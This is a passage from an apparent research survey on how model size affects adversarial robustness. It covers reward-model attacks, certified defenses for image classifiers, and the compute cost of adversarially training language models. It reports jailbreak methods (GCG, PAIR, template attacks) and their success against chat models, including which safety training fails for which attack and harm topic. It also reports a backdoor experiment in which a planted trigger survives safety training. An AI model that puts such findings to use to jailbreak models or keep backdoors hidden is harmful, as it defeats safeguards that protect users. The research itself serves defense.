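Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested the effect of size on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The paper tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three learned from 26 million pairs of better and worse answers, apparently without adversarial training.

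The researchers chose 100 prompts on which the models correctly scored one answer above three others. They edited each worse answer until it outscored the better one or the attack reached 512 steps. One attack makes simple changes to characters and words, one uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, and one uses another language model to generate plausible replacements. The table gives each attack's success rate, followed by its average number of steps.

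| Attack | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Gradient-guided replacements | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Plausible replacements | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The last row reports a different test, in which an attack succeeds if an unrelated sentence raises the score of the better answer at all. These attacks succeeded about four times as often against the largest model as against the smallest, though still rarely.

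The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust to all three editing attacks, while the smallest and largest models were about equally vulnerable. With 300 edited answers per attack, the 3-billion-parameter model's lead on the first two attacks is too large to be explained by which answers were chosen. But there is only one model of each size, and Howe and colleagues found that chance differences in training could matter more than a doubling in size. So the results don't show that 3 billion parameters is an especially good size. A large, steady benefit from size is still unlikely over this range, which is consistent with the mixed results for undefended Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers.

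Training data may have mattered more. Tamber and colleagues trained their own reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter base model on much less data. Without adversarial training, simple edits succeeded against it 93.3% of the time and gradient-guided replacements 95.3%. A combination of adversarial training methods cut these rates to 62.7% and 64.7%, close to the Skywork model's rates. The extra data may have helped about as much as adversarial training against these two attacks, although the datasets probably differed in quality too.

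Short attacks can make such differences look larger than they are. In a test on a search model, an attack using a smaller search succeeded 72.2% of the time without adversarial training and 9.3% with it. A larger search raised the rates to 99.7% and 78.0%. Comparing model sizes with a small attack budget could likewise make a model that takes longer to break look like one that rarely breaks.

Increasing model size without adversarial training improves average-case robustness if the training data is varied enough. In image models, it has produced almost no worst-case robustness at the standard perturbation radii, even with hundreds of millions of parameters. The evidence for text models is more limited, but it gives developers little reason to expect a larger model to withstand a determined search for adversarial inputs unless it has been trained against such a search.

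## Do provable guarantees improve with scale?

Certified accuracy rises with model size and training data, but in the largest networks tested so far, it has risen more slowly than clean accuracy. A better attack can't lower certified accuracy, as it can accuracy measured under attack. Researchers have scaled two kinds of certificate to ImageNet. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, and Lipschitz certification limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

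### Randomized smoothing

A smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to an image, runs an ordinary classifier on the noisy copy and repeats this many times. Its answer is the class with the most votes. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A noisy copy gets the winning class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the result:

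R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, or r/σ standard deviations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for any underlying classifier, this can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ each. The two values therefore can't become equal until r reaches R. With σ = 0.25, a vote split 90% to 10% gives R = 0.32, and a split of 99% to 1% gives R = 0.58.

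The certifier has to estimate the two probabilities from a sample because their exact values are unknown. The version of the formula in *Position* (2025) uses a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B. These bounds limit the radius even when every noisy copy gets the same class. The table assumes a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

| Noisy copies, all given the same class | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
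|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ |

Each noisy copy of an image takes a forward pass, so compute grows in proportion to the number of copies. Using a hundred times the compute raises the largest possible certified radius by only about half. Certification typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per image, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), and most studies certify at most 1,000 test images.

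*RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict a conservative lower bound on p_A. One pass through this network replaces thousands of noisy evaluations, and certified accuracy stays close to that of the full vote. Training the second network still requires data from noisy votes, so the method saves compute only when a developer certifies many inputs for the same classifier.

### Better denoisers and classifiers

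*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) lists the following results for the 2019 method on CIFAR-10.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 61% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| 0.75 | 65% | 32% | 33 |
| 1.0 | 66% | 22% | 44 |

Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which hides details that the classifier needs. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a standard ImageNet image has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the certified radius is usually around 1 or less.

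One remedy is to remove the noise before classifying each copy. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did this with a pretrained diffusion model, then classified the denoised copies with an ordinary pretrained classifier, without retraining either model. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 54% at a radius of 1, compared with 49% and 37% in the 2019 work.

This success is consistent with evidence that larger models with ordinary training withstand random noise better but still fail under attack. Smoothing turns resistance to random noise into a guarantee against the worst case, so it can benefit from progress in ordinary image models. However, the 2022 system differed from the earlier one in architecture, training data and method as well as size, so we can't estimate a scaling exponent from the gain. The compute for each vote also grows with the size of both models.

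### The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz certification takes one forward pass and involves no chance. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let M be the margin between the top two scores, and let L be the network's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. If an attacker changes the image by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L·r. The fastest way to close the margin is to lower the top score and raise the second by L·r/√2 each, which uses up √2·L·r of it. The answer therefore can't change while r is below

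R = M / (√2 · L)

The usual test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.14. A network with L = 1 needs a margin of 0.2 to certify an image at that radius.

A large margin M doesn't guarantee robustness without a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet started with a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. Multiplying a network's scores by ten doesn't increase the certified radius, because M and L grow by the same factor.

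#### Why multiplying layer bounds gave poor results

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, but multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. The product is usually far larger than L, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most.

Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but multiplying the two layers' constants gives a bound of 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the bound is about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times smaller.

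Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A stack of these layers also has a constant of 1, so the product of the layers' constants is exact. The nonlinear steps between layers can still shrink distances. ReLU, for example, sets all negative values to zero, so many Lipschitz networks instead use functions that preserve more information, such as sorting pairs of values.

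Training also has to produce large margins, usually with a loss that penalizes correct answers whose margins are too small. The choice of loss strongly affects the balance between accuracy and robustness. With a single Lipschitz architecture, Prach and Lampert reached 93.2% clean accuracy using one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 using another. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict in terms of slope: a network with a low L can't switch from one confident answer to another over a short distance, even where the true class changes over that distance.

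### Why Lipschitz networks stayed small

Most Lipschitz networks before 2026 had at most 32 million parameters, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt*. A few were much larger but gained little. On CIFAR-10, an LOT network with 18 million parameters certified 64.3% of images at a radius of 36/255, and an SLL network with 236 million certified 64.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2%, less than the 24.7% certified by another design with 39 million. These designs differ in more than size, but the Tiny-ImageNet result shows that having a billion parameters doesn't by itself guarantee better certified accuracy.

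Keeping the layers orthogonal took a lot of compute. An ordinary training step moves a matrix away from orthogonality. Many earlier methods therefore stored unconstrained parameters and computed an orthogonal matrix from them throughout training, often with matrix inverses or long series. Convolutions made this harder, and several methods handled them with Fourier transforms.

Two of the best earlier designs also made poor use of modern hardware. BRONet (2025) needs complex numbers for its Fourier transforms, and these take about as much memory and compute as 64-bit arithmetic. LiResNet (2023) repeatedly estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block and penalizes large values. Its training sometimes overflowed in the 16-bit format that Hu and colleagues tried, so they had to use 32 bits.

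Researchers also cannot simply switch to transformers, the architecture behind most very large models. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that it computes from the same input, so there is no limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. Researchers have designed modified attention layers that limit this rate, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

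### How LipNeXt reaches two billion parameters

LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal by changing the update rule. Instead of adding a correction to a matrix X, each training step multiplies it by a small rotation:

X ← X · exp(A)

A is computed from the gradient and is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −A), so exp(A) is orthogonal. Large networks train with small steps, so A is usually small and a few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are accurate enough. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to an update. The small errors from dropping the other terms build up, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

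LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, divided among the four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

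LipNeXt trains reliably in 16-bit arithmetic. On eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters completes one pass through ImageNet in 8.9 minutes, while a BRONet model with 86 million parameters takes 10.5 minutes.

### Size and data have opposite effects on CIFAR-10

The table compares LipNeXt with the two earlier designs. The gaps are the differences between clean and certified accuracy.

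| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Gap | Certified at 108/255 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 11.2 | 42.9% | 38.1 |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 11.0 | 42.5% | 39.1 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 10.3 | 45.9% | 35.6 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 11.8 | 43.3% | 41.7 |
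| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 9.0 | 54.9% | 33.3 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0 | 55.8% | 36.9 |

At about the same size, LipNeXt outperformed both earlier designs at each radius, so its advantage doesn't come only from scale. Quadrupling its size without new data raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting. The larger network may also have gained clean accuracy by giving up wide margins, since certified accuracy at the smallest radius still rose. On CIFAR-100, the same increase in size slightly improved certified accuracy even at 108/255.

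Training the 256-million-parameter network with added generated images raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smaller radius and 11.6 at the larger one. Clean accuracy rose by 3.2 points, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy narrowed at both radii. Doubling the network's size then widened the gap again, because clean accuracy rose more than certified accuracy.

CIFAR-100 is a partial exception. With generated data, the same doubling narrowed the gap at 36/255 from 10.9 to 8.4 points, though the gap at 108/255 grew slightly.

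### The gap on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean | Certified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% | 11.7 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 11.6 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% | 15.6 |
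| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.6 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% | 19.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 18.6 |

At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt certified 3.6 points more than BRONet trained without generated images, but only 0.5 points more than BRONet trained with them. So generated images did nearly as much for a small network as switching to a different design with 23 times the parameters. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt improved greatly on LiResNet, but the 22.4% it certified is far below the 54% that smoothing certified in 2022. Lipschitz certificates are much faster to compute than smoothing's, however, and don't depend on chance.

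The best test of size used 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. Each network has 32 layers and about twice as many parameters as the one in the row above.

| Width | Parameters | Clean | Certified | Gap in points | Certified ÷ clean accuracy | Certified error ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% | 17.6 | 57% | 1.30 |
| 1,456 | about 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% | 19.0 | 56% | 1.34 |
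| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% | 19.6 | 57% | 1.36 |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% | 20.3 | 58% | 1.39 |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% | 21.7 | 58% | 1.45 |

Certified accuracy rose by about 1.8 points with each doubling and showed no sign of leveling off. Clean accuracy rose by 2.8 points per doubling, so the gap widened from 17.6 to 21.7 points. The ratio of certified to clean error also grew. Between the smallest and largest networks, clean error fell with an exponent of about 0.075 in the number of parameters, and certified error with an exponent of about 0.035.

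Larger networks classified more images correctly, but the share of those images with a wide enough margin to be certified stayed at about 57%. If that share remained constant, the gap between clean and certified accuracy would grow with clean accuracy, reaching about 43 points when clean accuracy was 100%. Closing the gap would require larger margins as well as more correct answers.

These gains are steady but small. At 1.8 points per doubling, certifying half of the images would take about 2.5 trillion parameters. Adding depth helped less than adding width. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points of certified accuracy, and going from 64 to 128 added nothing.

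The series also kept the dataset fixed. Hu and colleagues have not yet trained LipNeXt on the much larger collections of captioned images that helped adversarial training.

### How far generated images can help

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, trained four kinds of Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 to 10 million generated images. All four benefited, but most of the gain came from the first million images. The table shows results for the largest LOT network, trained for 600 epochs, at a radius of 36/255.

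| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 64.4% | 12.2 |
| 1 million | 81.2% | 68.9% | 12.3 |
| 5 million | 81.4% | 69.1% | 12.4 |
| 10 million | 81.2% | 69.0% | 12.2 |

In the study by Altstidl and colleagues, certified accuracy levels off at about a million generated images, although Brau and colleagues cite the study as evidence that it rises monotonically with the number of images. Altstidl and colleagues contrast this plateau with adversarial training, which kept improving up to 100 million images. By a million images, the gap between their networks' training and test accuracy had mostly disappeared, so they concluded that further progress would have to come from larger models and better methods.

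The contrast is weaker than it looks, because training length was fixed in this experiment, whereas in adversarial training the run with more images also lasted longer. Each epoch used 35,000 generated images, so 600 epochs used 21 million. A network trained on a set of 1 million images saw each one about 21 times, and a network trained on 10 million saw each about twice. At this training length, fresh images were barely better than repeated ones.

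Tripling the number of training epochs raised the same LOT network's certified accuracy from 67.6% to 69.1% with generated images but slightly lowered it without them. Prach and Lampert, who found a gain of about 5 points for each doubling of real data, report that the trend continued when they added generated images. The point at which extra data stops helping probably depends on the network and the training schedule.

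Two explanations have been proposed for why generated images help. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* argues that they are easier to classify than real ones, so the network uses less capacity on hard cases that it could never certify. Altstidl and colleagues emphasize reduced overfitting, because networks with the largest difference between training and test accuracy usually gained the most. In both studies, a mixture of real and generated images worked better than generated images alone.

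Generated data doesn't improve every certificate. Altstidl and colleagues also tested convex bound propagation, which follows the set of allowed changes through the network and computes an outer boundary around all possible outputs. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, this method certified 35.1% of images when the network was trained without generated data, and none when it was trained with 5 million generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 53.7% to 94.6%, so the network had in effect become an ordinary classifier.

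Small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one is better. Altstidl and colleagues found that changing the random seed or learning-rate schedule could alter certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, and they trained each network only once. LipNeXt's lead over BRONet with generated data is 0.5 points, which is no larger than those changes.

### Comparing certificates with attacks

LipNeXt's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 81.7%, is higher than any robust accuracy reported under the standard ℓ∞ attack, but the certificate covers a much smaller set of changes. The standard attack can change all 3,072 color values by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, the standard ℓ∞ limit allows an ℓ2 length of about 6, compared with a certified radius of 1.

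Certified accuracy is well below accuracy under attack for the same threat model. The best network in the study by Altstidl and colleagues certified 41.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, while the best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% to 75% accuracy under AutoAttack. For the ℓ2 norm, LipNeXt certified 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, while the RobustBench models average 76.4% under attack at the larger radius of 0.5.

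Some of this difference comes from the proof technique, since certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy. The widening gap in the 400-class series could therefore reflect looser certificates as well as a real difference between clean and robust accuracy. Attacking the same networks at the same radius would help show how much each contributes.

### When a certificate can be wrong

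The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of the code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method, found errors that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded.

Power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large. Other methods approach the value from above, so stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary but the guarantee still holds.

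Small errors in each layer compound as networks get deeper. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1% more than assumed, the network's constant could be about 3% too low and its certified radii about 3% too large. LipNeXt's speed depends partly on truncated series and 16-bit arithmetic, which introduce such errors, so its guarantees hold only if the certifier accounts for them. A developer could do this by calculating, once per network and in higher precision, a safe upper bound on how much each trained layer can stretch distances.

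## How fast does the cost of defending a language model grow?

Larger language models take more compute to defend, but in the main measurement so far, that compute grew more slowly than model size. Whether defense became harder or easier with size therefore depended on the budget used for comparison. Canale made this measurement by reanalyzing the adversarial training runs that Howe and colleagues published for their Pythia classifiers.

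### The compute needed to reach a fixed target

Canale fixed a level of robustness and estimated how much defense compute each model needed to reach it, using a power law:

B(N) = a · N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, B is the defense compute, and a and α are fitted constants. Canale registered the target, the analysis code and the decision rule before seeing any results, so the outcome could not influence them.

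The main analysis covers the Spam task for eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs per size. A model met the target when a 128-step GCG attack succeeded at most 10% of the time at that checkpoint and the next one tested. Its clean accuracy also had to stay within two points of its starting value. Howe and colleagues had tested the models only every few rounds, so Canale knew only a range for the compute each run needed to reach the target, and fitted the law to those ranges.

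All 16 runs reached the target. The fitted defense compute grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. From the smallest model to the largest, size grew about 340-fold and the fitted defense compute about 33-fold. Pythia's pretraining compute is proportional to model size, so defense fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%.

### Harder and easier on the same data

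The table applies the Spam results to a model 100 times larger.

| Quantity | Grows as | Change for a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Defense compute | N^0.60 | 16 times as much |
| Defense compute ÷ pretraining compute | N^−0.40 | about a sixth |
| Adversarial training examples needed | N^−0.42 | about a seventh |
| Compute for a 128-step attack | N | 100 times as much |

Defending the larger model takes more compute, but less relative to pretraining. This holds across the exponent's uncertainty interval, where defense compute would rise between 7-fold and 36-fold, well below the 100-fold rise in pretraining compute.

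Defense compute as a share of pretraining compute depends on how developers pretrain larger models. If they increase the data in proportion to the parameter count N, as compute-optimal training recommends, pretraining compute grows as N². A model 100 times larger then takes 10,000 times the pretraining compute. If defense compute still grew as N^0.60, its share would fall to about 1/630 of the original. However, the Pythia runs can't show whether extra pretraining data would change the exponent.

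The last row of the table matters for the contest between attackers and defenders. The test allowed the same number of attack steps at every model size, and each step takes compute proportional to N. The attack compute that the models withstood therefore grew as N, while defense compute grew as N^0.60. This means the attack compute withstood grew as defense compute to the power 1/0.60, or about 1.7.

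That exponent favors the defender, even though Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for longer training of a single model. If the defender must also pretrain the larger model, total compute grows about as fast as N, and the advantage disappears.

### How well the runs support the exponent

Canale applied the same rules to three other tasks.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defense compute for a model 100 times larger |
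|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 16 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 10 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 6 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 5 times |

All four exponents are below 1. Canale still classed WordLength as undetermined because the registered rule required its interval to stay below 0.9, and the interval reached 0.93 after a correction for running eight analyses. On Spam, the exponent was 0.58 with a 5% target and 0.47 with a 20% target, and analyzing the two sets of training runs separately gave 0.65 and 0.55.

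A more serious problem is that the training schedule differed with model size. Small models may have used a lot of compute on weak attacks, which would inflate the estimate of the compute needed to defend them and make the exponent look too low. The four smallest models were trained the same way, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the schedule lowered the overall exponent.

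Extrapolating to much larger models is also risky. Canale proved that when a cost is the sum of several power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates later growth. If 90% of a small model's defense compute grows as N^0.5 and 10% grows as N, the part that began at 10% makes up more than half of the total in a model 100 times larger.

The Spam data show only weak evidence of such a bend (p = 0.06), but Canale saw a clearer one in a separate experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. That experiment measured the compute needed to train away risky answers to questions about power-seeking and similar dispositions, and it involved no attacks. The exponent was 0.48 over the whole range and 0.71 from 3 billion parameters upward.

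The exponents also depend on the defender knowing the attack, since GCG generated both the training and the test examples. When the models trained on random strings instead, no model of any size reached the 10% target against GCG. The attack's lowest success rates were 15% to 35%, so Canale couldn't estimate an exponent.

This knowledge made a large difference in another part of the Qwen2.5 experiment, where Canale planted a backdoor in models of five sizes. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every size. When it didn't, even 4,096 examples failed to remove the behavior at four of the five sizes.

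### Putting different attacks on one compute axis

Canale's analysis measures the defender's compute against a single attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the attacker's compute for three attacks on chat models, counting about 2·N·L FLOPs for a model with N parameters to process L tokens:

- The template attack wraps the harmful request in a ready-made prompt. Each attempt takes one reply from the target and one verdict from a judge model.
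- PAIR uses another language model, with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite the prompt after each failure. Its compute is added to the total.
- GCG tests 128 candidate strings per step and computes a gradient, which counts as three more passes.

For a target with 7 billion parameters and a 100-token input, the search in one GCG step takes about 180 trillion FLOPs, whereas generating a 250-token reply takes about 3.5 trillion.

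Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each attack for up to ten steps on 200 harmful requests. They plotted its success rate against the average compute used per request. The table gives the compute, in trillions of FLOPs, at which the success rate reached 50%, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
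| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, before fine-tuning | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
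| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Attack success rates alone miss much of the difference in compute between attacks and between targets, because they level off near 100%. All three attacks succeeded every time against Tulu 3 before fine-tuning, but GCG needed more than six times as much compute as the templates to reach a 50% success rate. Templates succeeded 99% of the time against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 98% of the time against the middle one, but they needed about 60% more compute to reach 50% against the middle model.

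The published totals are hard to reconcile with the formula. By the formula, a judge with 8 billion parameters reading 2,000 tokens, about the average length reported, would use 32 trillion FLOPs per verdict, but the published total for the entire template attack on the smallest model is 8.2 trillion. The totals are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures of compute. "Not reached" means only that a short search failed, since Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to 128 steps.

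#### Model size

Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute an attacker needed for 50% success grew as model size to the power of about 1.1 for GCG, but only 0.3 to 0.4 for PAIR and the templates. GCG's compute rose almost ninefold over the sixfold increase in size from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but only in proportion to size from 3 to 7 billion. The increase from 3 to 7 billion came mainly because each step took more compute, as the attacker needed few extra steps.

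#### Training stages

The Tulu 3 models each have 8 billion parameters and differ only in how much training they had received after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, gave the most protection. The next stage trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the last used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. By the end, a successful template attack took half as much compute as it had at the peak.

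Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data included too few attacks and that rewards for correct answers did little to encourage continued refusals. They tested the full sequence on only one model family, but these post-training choices changed the compute needed for a template attack about as much as a fourteenfold difference in size did among the Qwen2.5 models.

#### Safety reinforcement learning

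Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. This training raised the compute needed for a 50% attack success rate by 43% for PAIR and 16% for templates, but it also raised GCG's success rate from 36% to 67%. One likely reason is that the safety training used attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike normal text.

The protection also varied by subject. Under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% on the safety-trained model was lowest for cybercrime requests and about five times as high for harassment, the highest. An average over all subjects can therefore overstate how much compute an attacker with one goal needs.

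### Cheaper adversarial training

Most of the compute in GCG-based training goes into searching for attacks. Researchers have reduced this compute by attacking the numbers inside the model instead of the text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and each layer then computes further numbers, called activations. The trainer can change both continuously with PGD, as with the pixels of an image, without testing thousands of possible tokens.

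*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) applied adversarial training to the embeddings of five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, but the training also made the models more robust to text attacks. Generating each attack took about 1/128 of the compute used by R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, and the whole training run took 1/299.

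*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also attacked the activations at four layers. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with less than 1/700 as many passes through the model and about 1/36 of the GPU hours. The saving in passes looks larger because the count ignores how many passes the hardware can run at once.

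#### How the cost grows with size

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the compute for activation-based training at three model sizes, using tasks from the Pythia study. The table gives compute in trillions of FLOPs per 512-token example. The figures for ordinary training assume the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. The last column gives the success rate of a ten-step GCG attack on IMDB before and after training.

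| Model | Ordinary training | Activation-based training | Ratio | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 4.0 | 28.6 | 7.1 | 97% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 9.5 | 66.4 | 7.0 | 99% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 23.0 | 167.0 | 7.2 | 97% → 2% |

Compute per example grows in proportion to model size and is about seven times that of ordinary training. But the table doesn't show how many examples each model needed to reach the same level of robustness, so we can't compare this growth with Canale's exponent of 0.60. If larger models needed fewer examples here too, total compute would grow more slowly than model size.

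He et al. cut the compute per example by another 30% on average. They searched for attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in some layers removed, and trained only a small added component. GCG then succeeded 15% to 33% of the time on IMDB, so saving compute made the model somewhat less robust.

*MixAT* (2025) reports training costs for chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its method starts from paraphrased harmful requests and then alters their embeddings. A run of 300 training steps cost an estimated $8.30 for a model with 8 billion parameters and $52.70 for one with 32 billion, and the paper describes the growth as roughly linear. Each run lasted a fixed number of steps, so these figures don't show how the cost of reaching a given level of robustness grows with model size.

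A more efficient method may lower the constant a in Canale's law without changing α. If defense compute grows as N^0.60, a 299-fold reduction in compute offsets a 13,000-fold increase in model size. If it grows as N, the same reduction offsets only a 299-fold increase. No study of these more efficient methods seems to have measured α directly. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that activation-based training makes large-scale adversarial training practical, but it does not seem to measure α either.

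#### What the savings leave exposed

Activation-based training takes less compute than text-based training, but it can miss attacks that text-based training would cover. On PasswordMatch, it lowered GCG's success rate only from 92% to 88%, whereas R2D2, a text-based method, lowered it to 4%. Inputs in this task have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token attack changes them much more than it changes a movie review.

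*MixAT* counts an attack on a chat model as successful if any of seven methods, including simply asking, gets the model to comply with a harmful request. Models that its researchers trained only against altered embeddings complied with 68% to 93% of 40 harmful requests. Adding paraphrases to the training lowered the range to between 8% and 25%.

Including some GCG attacks in training lowered the rate further, from 15% to 5% on a model with 14 billion parameters, but training took about eight times as long. A defender who also needs protection against searches over text therefore loses part of the time saved by training on continuous attacks.

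### Which budget to compare

For a developer who pretrains models, the relevant figure is defense compute as a share of the whole training budget. That share was well under 1% for the Pythia classifiers, so even if it had grown with model size, it would have stayed manageable over a wide range of sizes. For a company that adapts a downloaded model, the absolute amount is more relevant because the company did no pretraining. If the Spam exponent holds, a model 100 times larger needs 16 times the defense compute.

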